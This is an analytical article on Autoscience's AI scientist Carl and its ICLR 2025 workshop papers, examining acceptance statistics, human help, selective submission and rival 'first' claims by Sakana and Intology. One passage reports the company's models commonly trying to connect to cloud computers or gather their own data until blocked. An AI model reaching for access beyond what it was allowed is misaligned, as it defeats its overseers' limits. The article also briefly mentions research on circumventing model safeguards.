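# Carl, the AI system whose papers passed peer review at ICLR 2025 workshops

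## What Autoscience submitted and what was accepted

Autoscience Institute, a small start-up in California, developed Carl, an AI system that proposes ideas for machine-learning research, runs experiments to test them and writes papers on the results. In early 2025 the company submitted four of Carl's papers to workshops of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. According to the company, the workshops accepted three. The reviewers did not know that an AI system had written the papers. Autoscience presented Carl as the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research. Within two weeks Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, made much the same claim about its own, similar system.

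*What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, an article by the science journalist Claudia López Lloreda published in Undark on 26 January 2026, opens with Carl's case. She writes that the human reviewers found the papers "good enough for the conference" and that Carl had authored them "with varying levels of human input". Both phrases are imprecise, though readers need some knowledge of how machine-learning researchers publish to see by how much.

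A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Companies train such models further to follow instructions, so that they can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. A chatbot uses a model to reply to a user's messages. An AI scientist connects one or more models to other software to carry out the stages of a study. According to AI News (2025), a trade site, Carl starts from existing research and picks a direction and a hypothesis, then writes and runs the code for an experiment and plots the data, and finally compiles a paper. Other systems of this kind include Robin and Kosmos, from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, and The AI Scientist, from Sakana.

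The papers were conference papers. Researchers in many sciences publish mainly in journals, but machine learning researchers publish much of their work at big conferences. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* lists ICLR as one of the three premier ones. Authors submit a finished manuscript by a deadline. The organisers then send it out for peer review, in which several other researchers in the field read it, comment on it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. An organiser or area chair weighs the reviews and decides, a step called meta-review. If the paper is accepted, the authors present it at the meeting as a talk or a poster.

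In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, so that reputation and friendship do not affect the judgement. This also meant that a manuscript from an AI system looked like any other anonymous submission. The reviewers would not have seen the name "Carl", and Autoscience needed no special arrangement to keep them from knowing that the work came from an AI system.

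ICLR has a main conference, which is its most selective programme, and a set of workshops, which are one-day themed meetings with their own organisers and reviewers and usually a lower bar for acceptance. Autoscience's claims all concern workshops, so Carl's papers were "accepted at the conference" only if that phrase includes the workshops.

### From coursework to the announcement of March 2025

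Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's chief executive, had worked on machine-learning projects at MIT and at X, Alphabet's lab for long-shot projects. Carl started as a way to get through his coursework. He told Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...*, that he had several final projects due for machine-learning seminars and found the process "quite systematic and repetitive". He wrote software to see how well a language model could come up with an idea, read related research, implement the idea and write the paper. The software sped up one of the projects considerably. Cowan concluded that AI systems were very close to automating AI research.

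Built In SF's *Autoscience Institute*, a profile on a jobs site, lists 2024 as the company's founding year and six as its number of employees. Buntz calls Cowan the founder, while Undark calls him a co-founder. Cowan spoke of condensing ten years of AI research into one, with "hundreds of thousands" of automated researchers building on each other's work. He told Buntz that putting Carl's output through peer review would build credibility for the company's systems, much as it does for human scientists. Autoscience therefore had a commercial interest in the result, and it was the source of most of what the press has printed about Carl.

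Autoscience announced the acceptances on 3 March 2025 in a post titled "Meet Carl: The first AI system to produce academically peer-reviewed research". *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a paper on the failings of AI scientists, lists the post under that title in its references. AI News reported the same day that the papers had been accepted in the Tiny Papers track, ICLR's format for very short papers. It also quoted the company's statement that Carl had written "multiple academic papers that passed peer review at workshops". The two descriptions would be compatible if the workshops took very short papers, but the article does not specify this or give the number of submissions. Buntz's report of 26 April gives the figure of three acceptances out of four submissions, which Undark repeated nine months later.

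AI News reported in March that Autoscience's staff had helped write the related work section of Carl's first paper and polished its language, and that updates to the system made this unnecessary for the later submissions. This was some of the "human input" Undark mentioned, and the change would account for the phrase "varying levels."

The same AI News article reported that Autoscience had already withdrawn Carl's papers from the workshops. The company said that conference organisers might need time to write rules for research by autonomous systems, and that it wanted to avoid "unnecessary controversy" until then. It still argued that legitimate results should enter the public record wherever they came from, and that readers should be able to tell purely AI-generated work from human work. It planned to propose a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, where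 autonomous systems could openly submit papers.

The acceptance and the withdrawal became public on the same day, almost eight weeks before the workshops. ICLR 2025 took place in Singapore from 24 to 28 April, according to a notice from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The call for papers for one of the workshops, *Towards Agentic AI for Science* (2025), gives its dates as 27 and 28 April. "Accepted" refers to the decision on a manuscript, and if Autoscience did withdraw the papers it announced in March, nobody presented them in Singapore.

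### The rival claim and the full-length paper

Sakana AI announced its own result in the same month. On 15 March Buntz (2025), in *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review*, reported that a paper by Sakana's system had passed peer review at an ICLR workshop. Two days later he added in an editor's note that Autoscience had announced a similar result on 3 March and that he was looking into both claims. Scientific American reported that Sakana had submitted three papers to a single workshop, which accepted one. Sakana had also asked first, and it thanked the ICLR leadership and the workshop's organisers for their full cooperation. The reviewers knew that some of the submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

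In April, Buntz listed Autoscience's three responses to the comparison with Sakana: Carl had a higher acceptance rate (three of four papers against one of three), its papers had gone through meta-review, and they had gone to standard workshops, whereas Sakana's had gone to one that concentrates on negative results. The acceptance rates are weak evidence because they cover so few papers. If one decision had gone the other way for each company, Carl would have had two of four papers accepted and Sakana two of three, reversing the order. The rates also come from different workshops with different reviewers, so they would be hard to compare even with larger numbers.

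In the 26 April article, published while the conference was under way, Buntz reported Autoscience's further claim that an ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by Carl. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* examines how early in a language model's reply one can predict that the model will refuse a request. An improved version of Carl produced the paper, building on an idea from the initial workshop submissions. Autoscience said that people had made only minor edits, to citations and formatting.

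ICLR's website lists this paper with its abstract. This listing is the strongest evidence in the case because it comes from the conference and not from the company. It confirms that ICLR 2025 included a paper with this title. Autoscience remains the source for the claims that Carl wrote it and for how little help Carl had.

### Where the record is unclear

It is unclear whether the full-length paper is one of the "three of four". Buntz, who interviewed Cowan, counts it separately, writing that the company was "fresh off" three acceptances and now claimed "a bigger coup". If he is right, Carl had four acceptances from at least five submissions, and Undark's sentence describes only the first batch. The remark about an improved version of Carl also suggests that this was a separate, later acceptance, as does the word "full-length", which would distinguish the paper from the very short ones of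 March.

Later accounts are less clear. When Autoscience raised $14 million in March 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Autoscience builds automated research lab for machine learning models with $14M* (2026) described the paper as "based on initial workshop submissions", which then "became a full-length paper", so it could be an expanded version of something the workshops had already accepted. In its press release for the funding round, Autoscience was even vaguer. It wrote that its system had been the first to produce "a peer-reviewed scientific research paper" for an ICLR 2025 workshop, and did not mention three acceptances or four submissions.

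The evidence best fits the reading that the full-length paper was in addition to the three. Buntz's report directly supports only this reading, and an expanded version of a short paper would still have been a separate submission. The timing is unclear because the press reports do not give the date of the decision. Either the improved Carl wrote the paper and a workshop reviewed it between early March and late April, or the paper was accepted at about the same time as the others and Autoscience publicised it later.

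If the full-length paper was not part of the first batch, then the one paper that anyone can look up by name on ICLR's site is not among the three that Undark counted. The three-in-four figure would then rest on the company's word, repeated by journalists. None of the reports by AI News, Buntz, SiliconANGLE or Undark quotes a workshop organiser or a reviewer who handled the papers. There is no particular reason to think the figure is false. ICLR's organisers could have contradicted it at any time since April 2025, and these reports include no such denial, though that is weaker support than a confirmation would be.

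Autoscience said in March that it had withdrawn Carl's papers, yet ICLR's site lists one. The company may have withdrawn the short papers of the first batch and left the later, full-length one in place. But it said in March that it was waiting for rules on AI-generated submissions, and that reason should still have applied in April unless the rules appeared in under two months. Buntz does not mention the withdrawal, but he refers to Carl's "workshop appearance", which suggests that the paper stayed in the programme. Autoscience may also have withdrawn this paper, with the entry remaining on the site. The first explanation needs fewer assumptions, but neither the company nor the conference has published a statement that settles the matter.

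The press reports do not give the titles of the other papers, though Buntz's editor's note of 17 March links to one of them as an example. Nor do the reports identify the workshops, beyond Autoscience's description of them as standard, or make clear whether the four papers went to one workshop or several. Each workshop sets its own bar for acceptance, so readers cannot look up how high it was without the names. The coverage also omits the rejected paper's subject and the reviewers' reasons for turning it down, which might have shown where Carl's work fell short in the eyes of people who thought a human had written it.

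## What acceptance at a conference workshop means

Carl's papers were judged by the organisers of individual workshops, not by ICLR itself. The conference's workshop chairs choose which workshops to hold, and the organisers of each workshop recruit reviewers and pick the papers. For 2025, ICLR doubled the number of workshops from 20 to 40. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* describes a workshop as "an informal, cutting edge venue for discussion of works in progress". The chairs' *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025*, by Dieng, Oala and colleagues, told organisers to encourage ongoing or new work and to welcome submissions of varying length and scope, partly as a way in for junior researchers.

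A workshop paper is often a first report on unfinished work. Many main-conference papers began as workshop papers, as Sakana AI pointed out when it announced its own result.

### From submission to decision

Each workshop sets its own procedure within ICLR's rules. The Building Trust in LLMs workshop at ICLR 2025 published its procedure in some detail. The press reports do not name the workshops that accepted Carl's papers, so this one is only an example.

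By 13 February 2025, authors had to upload a PDF to OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use for submissions and reviews. They removed their names, affiliations and acknowledgements. A long paper could have up to nine pages of main text, and a tiny paper two to four. Reviewers only had to read the main text, so they could skip the appendices, where authors often put the details of their methods. The organisers promised decisions by 5 March, 20 days after the deadline.

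In those weeks the reviewers write comments and usually give a score. At the workshop Sakana chose, a 6 meant a weak accept and a 7 an accept. In the meta-review that follows, the organiser does not have to follow the average score, and can reject a paper the reviewers liked or accept one they did not. Dieng and colleagues also told organisers to stay out of decisions on papers from their own institutions.

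In main-conference review, authors see the reviews, answer them and improve the paper, and the reviewers respond. Sakana AI noted that the workshop process lacks this exchange. Workshop authors therefore normally cannot rebut a mistaken objection, and reviewers cannot press a question the paper leaves open.

Unlike main-conference papers, workshop papers don't always enter the field's permanent published record. The Building Trust workshop had no archival proceedings and took papers that were under review elsewhere, but the workshop that reviewed Sakana's papers offered authors the option of formal proceedings.

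Dieng and colleagues required every ICLR workshop to notify authors by 5 March 2025, with no extensions, and to load its accepted papers into ICLR's website by the same day. If the workshop kept to that rule, it accepted Carl's full-length paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, no later than about two days after Autoscience's first announcement, and the company publicised the acceptance more than seven weeks later. The entry on ICLR's site could then date from before the company withdrew Carl's papers. But such an early acceptance is hard to reconcile with the report that an improved Carl wrote the paper by building on an idea from the first batch, because it leaves little time between the two. A late round of submissions to the workshop would resolve this, but there is no direct evidence of one.

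### Tiny Papers

AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) says the March acceptances were in ICLR's "Tiny Papers track". ICLR's chairs for diversity, equity and inclusion launched that track in 2023. ICLR's *Tiny Papers Strike Back* (2023) calls it an experiment to welcome under-represented and non-traditional researchers. Papers could have at most two pages of main content, and the chairs hoped for early results and pilot ideas.

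The track's criteria differed from those of ordinary review. Its last stand-alone call, ICLR's *Call for Tiny Papers 2024, a DEI initiative*, asked that papers be clear, correct and reproducible. They did not have to be significant, impactful or novel, or to beat earlier results on standard tests. Reviewers chose among five ratings, from "Needs Clarification" up to "High Impact". The middle rating, "Clear, Correct, and Reproducible", was for papers that met the criteria but were not expected to influence the field.

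The 2024 call also required the first or last author to self-identify as a member of an under-represented group. ICLR interpreted this broadly to include people who had never submitted to such a conference and people outside any funded research organisation.

In 2025 ICLR no longer had a separate track for tiny papers. Its *Tiny Papers in 2025* told authors that each workshop would run its own track for tiny or short papers, with its own page limits and criteria. This explains why Carl's acceptances are described in two ways, since a tiny paper at ICLR that year was also a workshop paper.

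It also means that the 2024 criteria may not have applied to Carl. Some organisers kept the old rules. One workshop that took up the format still required an author from an under-represented group, according to its *Tiny Papers Track* page. Others may have dropped the rule, and it is unclear from the coverage what Carl's workshops did. ICLR's general advice for 2025 stayed close to the original idea, however. Dieng and colleagues wanted the short tracks to favour "less-than-full-conference papers", such as a test of a simple unpublished idea or a follow-up experiment on someone else's paper. A system that can run one small experiment and write it up suits that format well, although the format was meant as an entry route for beginners.

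The only account of what the reviewers thought of Carl's short papers comes from a competitor, Sakana AI. In a footnote to its own announcement, Sakana discussed "another group" that had submitted partly AI-generated papers to the Tiny Papers track. It did not name Autoscience, but the details match, including the human-written related work section. According to Sakana, the group's technical report showed that reviewers had, on average, recommended rejecting the papers. The organisers accepted them anyway, which Sakana attributed to the track's aim of being inclusive.

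Sakana had an obvious motive to play down a rival that had announced first, but others could check its claim, because it attributed the figure to the group's own report and pointed readers to the published reviews of two of the papers. Undark wrote that the papers were good enough "according to the humans involved in the review process". If Sakana's claim is right, the organisers would have made that judgement for at least some of the papers, against the view of the average reviewer, which considerably changes what the headline result means.

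### Three out of four

Chris Lu, Cong Lu and their co-authors, the team behind Sakana's system, later published a full account of it in Nature, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). The paper gives ICLR 2025 acceptance rates of 70% at the workshop that reviewed their papers, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), and 32% at the main conference. The gap is normal. Sakana puts the usual range at 60–70% for workshops of this kind and 20–30% for the main programmes of leading machine-learning conferences.

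The acceptance rates at Carl's unnamed workshops are not known, and a short-paper track may have had a different rate from the rest of its workshop. One can only calculate how likely three acceptances out of four would be at various plausible rates.

Suppose each paper has a 70% chance of acceptance and the four decisions are independent. There are four ways to have exactly three papers accepted, one for each paper that could be the odd one out, and each has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3. Together they come to 0.41. The chance that all four get in is 0.7 multiplied by itself four times, or 0.24. Three or more acceptances therefore happen about 65% of the time. The same sum for other rates gives:

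| Chance for each paper | Exactly three accepted | All four accepted | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (ICLR 2025 main conference) | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 31% |
| 60% | 35% | 13% | 48% |
| 70% (ICBINB) | 41% | 24% | 65% |

So someone who submits four typical papers to a workshop like ICBINB would probably get a result like Carl's. At the main conference's acceptance rate, that result would be fairly unusual.

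The calculation depends on two doubtful assumptions. Independence is the easier one to question. One system produced all four papers, so they may have shared its weaknesses, and if several went to the same workshop, they may have shared reviewers. The papers would then tend to succeed or fail together. At a 32% acceptance rate, this raises the chance of three or more acceptances above the 10% in the table, towards 32% in the extreme case where all four papers get the same result. At a 70% rate, it makes little difference.

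The other assumption is that the papers were typical of what the venue receives, which is what one would like to find out. An acceptance rate also depends on who submits. Researchers tend to send their strongest finished work to the main conference, so a typical workshop paper would probably have less than a 32% chance there, and a two-page paper would have almost no chance.

The result also doesn't show how capable Carl is. With only four papers, a standard 95% confidence interval for Carl's underlying acceptance rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so its papers could be usually rejected or almost always accepted. The estimate also covers only the papers that Autoscience chose to submit, and the company has not told the press how many Carl wrote.

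Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applied similar reasoning to Sakana's single acceptance. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, she said that a mediocre graduate student would surely get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions. At that rate, three typical papers would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. Carl's three acceptances out of four are better than one in three, but well within what ordinary workshop papers achieve.

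### How often reviewers agree

Whether a paper is accepted depends a good deal on luck as well as on its quality. The NeurIPS conference's organisers tested this in 2014 and again in 2021 by giving roughly a tenth of the submissions to two committees, which reviewed them independently. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Lu and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in more detail because they needed a human standard for testing an automated reviewer. They treat the first committee's decisions as correct and score the second's against them. The committees agreed on 73% of the papers. The second committee rejected 52% of the papers the first had accepted and accepted 17% of those the first had rejected.

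Much of the 73% agreement would arise by chance, because most submissions to such a conference are rejected. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would agree on about 63% of them, and each would reject 75% of the other's choices. With the real committees, that 75% fell to 52%. A slide on the NeurIPS website summarises the two experiments as "little correlation between independent committees". That is a bit too harsh, but the reviewers' judgement removed only about a third of the disagreement that a lottery would produce.

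A more recent figure comes from ICLR, though it compares software with people rather than two groups of people. Lu and colleagues ran their automated reviewer, a language model that writes five reviews and then a meta-review, on papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers it would accept and the share of rejected papers it would reject. It scored 66%, the same as one NeurIPS committee scored against the other. But the errors went in opposite directions. The software was lenient and accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human committees disagreed mostly about which papers deserved to get in. The matching scores therefore show that ICLR's decisions are hard to predict from the papers, but not how often a second human panel would have reversed them.

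These experiments used submissions to a large, competitive conference. Workshop review may well be noisier, because the reviewers have less time and the authors cannot reply, but neither experiment measured it. Other reviewers might have rejected some of Carl's three accepted papers, or accepted the fourth. Even if all four papers were equally good, reviewers would often accept three and reject one, so the rejected paper was not necessarily the worst.

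### "Passed peer review at an AI conference"

People in Carl's field reviewed the papers without knowing who had written them, and the workshop organisers accepted three. The claim holds to that extent, if Autoscience's count is correct. The phrase "at an AI conference" is weaker, because machine-learning researchers take "accepted at ICLR" to mean accepted at the main conference, and Carl has no main-conference paper. The start-up Intology has made that stronger kind of claim about its system Zochi, reporting a paper in the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, although Scientific American noted that people checked the results and dealt with the reviewers.

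Autoscience was more careful than some journalists to distinguish the workshops from the conference. Its March 2025 statement specified workshops. The Undark article does not use the word, and AI News mistakenly called ICLR itself a workshop.

Buntz reported that Autoscience ranked Carl above Sakana's system partly because Carl's papers had passed meta-review at standard workshops, not a niche one. Autoscience is right about the meta-review. Sakana had arranged in advance to withdraw its papers, so the organisers never held a meta-review of its successful one, and Sakana AI conceded that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. Lu and colleagues later added that, according to the organisers, the paper would in all likelihood have been accepted. But meta-review makes acceptance harder only if it can lead to the rejection of a paper that the reviewers favoured. If Sakana's footnote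 is right, Carl's short papers were accepted at meta-review even though the reviewers, on average, wanted to reject them.

The point about standard workshops is weaker. ICBINB's subject was unusual, but its acceptance rate was at the top of the normal range for workshops. Its organisers did not ask for less, either. *ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, Williams's call for papers, listed rigour, novelty, clarity, reproducibility and depth of insight as the criteria. That is more than ICLR had asked of tiny papers the year before, when novelty was optional. A standard workshop can still run an easier track for short papers, so calling a workshop standard does not show how high the bar was for the first three papers.

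Autoscience's reply works better for the full-length paper, because the objection about tiny papers does not apply to it. The press coverage does not include the paper's review scores, so we can't tell from it whether the reviewers wanted the paper accepted or the organisers overruled them again.

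## How much of the work was done by the AI

The reviewers of Carl's papers read finished manuscripts, which did not show who or what had produced each part. Most of what the public knows about how Carl and Autoscience's staff divided the work comes from the company itself.

### From reading to finished text

Carl starts by reading published papers and forming a hypothesis. The AI News account doesn't mention anyone at the company suggesting hypotheses, but it doesn't mention who chose the subject area either. Other developers have been more open about this, with Sakana saying it gave The AI Scientist the workshop's theme and Intology saying it gave its system, Zochi, a general field of research. Cowan told Buntz that people are better than language models at long-horizon planning, and that combining human strategy with a model's ability to read seemed like the first step towards meaningful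 progress. He was speaking generally, but the remark suggests that somebody at Autoscience decided what Carl should work on.

Staff also copied text between programs by hand, because Carl sometimes relied on newer models, including "Deep Research" models, that had no API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Autoscience expected to automate this once the APIs existed. AI News does not specify the stage at which the copying happened, but tools of this kind search and summarise literature, so much of it probably came early. Only a log of the exchanges would show whether staff passed on Carl's requests and returned the answers unchanged, which is clerical work, or reworded requests or asked again after poor answers, which would be a contribution to the research.

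While Carl ran its experiments, staff sent a "continue" or "stop" signal at certain points to avoid wasting computing time. They also limited what Carl could access for the experiments it designed. Cowan said that the company's models very commonly try to connect to cloud computers or collect their own data, and that Autoscience had completely blocked this for these experiments.

According to AI News, the staff reviewed every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments and checked that the ideas were new before submitting anything. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and Berkeley also examined the work at a hackathon. These checks took a lot of skilled labour. Sakana, which built its own system, also describes verifying AI outputs as time-intensive in the abstract of its workshop talk, *The AI Scientist-v2*. AI News does not report how often Carl's experiments failed when rerun, or what the staff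 did when one failed. If they dropped the paper, they were selecting among Carl's outputs, and if they repaired the code, they did part of the experiment themselves.

After Carl wrote each paper, staff corrected the citations and formatting by hand. The company says only the first paper also needed staff help with the related work section and the language.

Correcting citations can matter more than fixing formatting, because language models sometimes invent references or attach real ones to the wrong claim. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe an automated check of the references in all 253 complete submissions to Agents4Science, an online conference they organised in October 2025 where AI systems were the main authors. Only about 44% of the papers had no suspect references. Sakana left its system's citations alone,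 and the successful paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network from 1997, to a 2016 work by other people. A reviewer who notices such a mistake may trust the rest of the paper less. Correcting the citations may therefore have improved Carl's chances, depending on how many errors the staff found.

The help with the related work section was also intellectual work. That section explains how a paper differs from earlier research, which is part of the argument that the result is new, and writing it requires understanding both the paper and the earlier research.

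Accounts differ somewhat on how much people edited the papers. Lu and colleagues, who name Carl in the supplement to their study, wrote that people "manually edited several sections of the papers", in the plural. They are competitors, and they may have been counting the citation and formatting edits, which applied to every paper. But they also noted that outsiders cannot use Carl or Zochi, which makes it hard to judge how often people intervened.

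### Whether "continue" and "stop" affect the research

According to AI News, the signals made Carl's projects more efficient without influencing "the specifics of the research itself". This is plausible in a narrow sense, because a person who can send only one of two signals cannot propose a hypothesis, change a line of code or soften a conclusion. If a project runs to the end, its content is what Carl would have produced without the signals.

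However, the signals determine which projects are finished. Suppose Carl starts 80 projects and the staff stop half of the remaining ones at each of three checkpoints, which leaves ten. Those ten will be much like the other 70 if the staff choose at random, but if they keep the more promising half each time, the ten will be roughly the best eighth of Carl's work, as far as the staff can tell, without anyone having changed a word. The company's statement would then be misleading about the batch as a whole, even though it was true of each paper.

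How much it matters that staff could stop a run depends on what they based the decision on. Stopping a run because the program has crashed takes little scientific judgement, and a short script could do it, but stopping one because the early results look dull takes the kind of judgement a supervisor exercises over a student. AI News says the purpose was to save computing resources, which fits both cases, since abandoning projects that will not make a paper also saves resources. It is also unclear whether Carl took a stop signal into account when it chose its next idea. If it did, the staff influenced the content of later projects too.

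Sakana's team also filtered its system's work at each stage, and Lu and colleagues defend this in a similar way. They write that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers in their final form, along with many others and at greater cost. That is true of the papers, but somebody would then have had to pick three from a much larger pile, so filtering early saves money without removing the human choice.

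Autoscience's staff, not the system, decided whether Carl should go on, however little time that took. A program can make such decisions too. The AI Scientist runs its experiments in four stages, and at the end of each one a language model compares the results and picks the most promising to build on.

### Autonomy and selection

Here, autonomy means the share of research steps and choices handled by the system rather than by people. Selection means people choosing which of the system's outputs to submit. The two can vary independently. For example, a system might write every paper without help while its developers submit only the best ones, which would give reviewers too favorable an impression of its work.

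Choosing which papers to submit can have a large effect. Suppose one in ten of a system's papers is good enough for a certain workshop, and that the papers succeed or fail independently. If the system writes twenty papers, the chance that at least one is good enough is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A developer who can recognise that paper and submits it alone will usually get an acceptance, even though most of the system's papers are not good enough.

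Getting several acceptances this way takes more papers. With twenty to choose from, the chance of finding at least three good ones is only about 32%, and it takes about fifty to raise it to 89%. Producing fifty is fairly easy for a machine. Jeff Clune, one of the leaders of the Sakana study, gave Scientific American an estimate of about $140 for a paper by The AI Scientist, so fifty would cost about $7,000. Recognising the good ones is harder, and a developer who picked at random would have only a one in ten chance of choosing a good paper each time.

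Lu and colleagues have published how many ideas, experimental attempts and write-ups they selected from for each of The AI Scientist's three submissions, and Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* gives the reviewers' scores.

| Submission | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
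| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |

The first two papers came from the same 25 ideas, so in total people narrowed 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups down to three papers. The successful paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts did not work. It was also chosen from the most write-ups, but three papers are too few to show that this is why it succeeded.

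Sakana's two descriptions of how it chose which papers to submit differ slightly. According to Lu and colleagues, the criteria were whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and matched the idea, and whether the manuscript was in order. Those are fairly mechanical checks, although the first also involved judging whether current models could carry out the idea. In its announcement, Sakana AI says the team submitted the papers they "thought were the top 3", considering quality and diversity, which sounds more like a supervisor's judgment.

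The announcement also states that people "merely" supplied the broad topic and picked the papers. For the pest detection paper, they also looked for real-world datasets on the website Kaggle, changed the system's instructions to favour applied fields such as agriculture, and picked an idea to go with one of the datasets.

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that Sakana's results were "a bit misleading" because the team had used human judgement to pick outputs that might get in. He argued that the experiment therefore showed what people and AI can do together rather than what AI can do alone.

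If people choose among an AI system's papers, some of the credit for an acceptance is theirs. Human researchers also abandon most of their ideas and submit the work that turned out well. This doesn't diminish their authorship, because the person who chooses is also the one who gets the credit.

A system could in principle select its own papers. Lu and colleagues tried their automated reviewer on the three submissions. With its usual instructions, written for a leading conference, it rated all three below the acceptance threshold. After the team adjusted the instructions for a workshop, it rated only one above the threshold, the same paper the human reviewers liked. A random pick would be right a third of the time, so this is only weak evidence that software could take over the selection.

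For Carl, the press reports include neither the corresponding numbers nor how Autoscience chose its four papers. Cowan told Buntz that "sometimes we produce more papers than we can even read ourselves", but he said this in April about internal studies. The workshop submissions were earlier in the year, when the pool may have been smaller. The reported three acceptances out of four could be three-quarters of Carl's output or, if it had written forty papers, three of forty, with the other 36 never submitted.

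### Carl on a scale of autonomy

Agents4Science asked its authors to grade the AI's share of the work in each of four stages of their research. According to Bianchi and colleagues, A means that people did at least 95% of the work, B that they did between 50% and 95%, C that AI did between 50% and 95%, and D that AI did at least 95%. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* adds an overall score out of 12, which fits a scale from 0 points for an A to 3 for a D.

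Autoscience did not grade Carl in this way, but its account is detailed enough for a rough attempt.

| Stage | Reported human part | First paper | Later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Checks for novelty; perhaps copying between models; choice of topic not reported | C or D | C or D |
| Experimental design and code | Continue and stop signals; limits on data and computing; code review and reruns | C or D | C or D |
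| Data analysis | None reported | D | D |
| Writing | Citations and formatting; for the first paper also related work and language | C | C or D |

That gives the first paper 9 to 11 points out of 12 and the later ones 9 to 12. The D for data analysis is the least certain grade, because it rests on the lack of any report that people helped. The range for the later papers is mostly due to the scale, which doesn't specify what its percentages measure. Carl did nearly all the work if measured by time, since a stop signal takes a few seconds and a run can take many hours, but it did a smaller share if measured by important decisions.

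Many authors at Agents4Science reported at least as much autonomy as Autoscience did. Of the complete submissions, 23.3% had a D in all four stages, compared with 14.9% of the accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that better work tended to involve more human help, but the evidence is weak. The conference accepted 48 papers, of which about seven were fully AI-driven. The rate among submissions would have given about eleven, and chance could easily account for the difference.

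At Agents4Science, human authors tended to do more in the early stages, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and left more of the analysis and writing to the AI. Autoscience describes the opposite pattern for Carl, with most of the reported human help coming at the end, on the text. Carl may have been unusually independent at the start of a project, or the company may have listed the visible tasks and not thought of choosing a topic as part of the work.

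The scale also has no grade for choosing which paper to submit. A developer could generate a hundred papers without working on them, submit the best one and truthfully report a D for every stage.

### Three claims to be first

Autoscience, Sakana and Intology have each claimed a "first" for their systems. According to the forum post *AI-authored papers*, ICLR 2025 workshops accepted two papers by Zochi before the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted a Zochi paper for its main proceedings. The ACL paper expands one of the two workshop papers, a study of how to get around language models' safeguards.

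| | Carl | The AI Scientist-v2 | Zochi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Autoscience | Sakana AI | Intology |
| Venue | ICLR 2025 workshops | One ICLR 2025 workshop | ICLR 2025 workshops, then ACL 2025 main proceedings |
| Result | Three of four papers accepted, plus a full-length paper | One of three papers above the reviewers' threshold, withdrawn before a final decision | Two workshop papers and one main-conference paper accepted |
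| Human edits to the papers | Citations and formatting; related work and language in the first | None | For the ACL paper: figures, citation formatting, minor fixes |
| Other human work | Continue and stop signals, copying, checking, choice of papers | Topic, some datasets, filtering at each stage, choice of papers | Research field, checking results and code, replies to reviewers, choice of paper |
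| "First" is true if it means | The first announced acceptance of papers mostly produced by AI | The first paper without human edits that reviewers favoured | The first paper mostly produced by AI in a leading conference's main proceedings |

Autoscience's case for being first is that it announced its result before the others, but the announcements may not have followed the order of the decisions. All the workshops had the same deadline for notifying authors, so Carl's, Sakana's and Zochi's workshop results probably arrived within days of each other. Lu and colleagues call the three experiments concurrent, which seems fair.

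Cowan told Buntz that, to his knowledge, this was the first time "legitimate, end-to-end AI-generated research" had passed peer review. That claim is stronger than the date alone supports. "End-to-end" does not fit the first paper, because humans helped with the related work. It fits the later short papers better, if one accepts Autoscience's account of them and does not count the citations.

Lu and colleagues call the paper by Sakana's system the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a standard scientific peer-review process, and the claim remained in their study when Nature published it in March 2026. The claim depends on the word "fully". Sakana's system wrote everything from the title to the last reference, and nobody edited the result. Carl's papers do not meet that standard because staff corrected the citations and formatting in all of them.

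The two companies also mean different things by "pass". Sakana counts a paper as having passed if the reviewers' average score is above the workshop's threshold, because its paper never went to a final decision. Autoscience counts the organisers' decision to accept. If passing requires both, Sakana's paper did not pass, and neither did Carl's short papers if Sakana is right about their reviews.

Intology did not count workshop papers, including its own, when it claimed that Zochi was the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a top-tier conference. The LessWrong post *zochi publishes a paper* includes the full announcement. Intology has the best case of the three on venue. ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, and the meta-review score for Zochi's paper put it in the top 8.2%.

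The word "independently" is harder to defend, because according to the same announcement, people supplied the research field, made the figures, and checked all the results and code before submission. Zochi may have done most of the research, but people wrote the replies to the reviewers without using it, and a good reply can change a reviewer's mind. There was selection here too, since Intology submitted only this paper, which it considered valuable enough, from a pool of unknown size.

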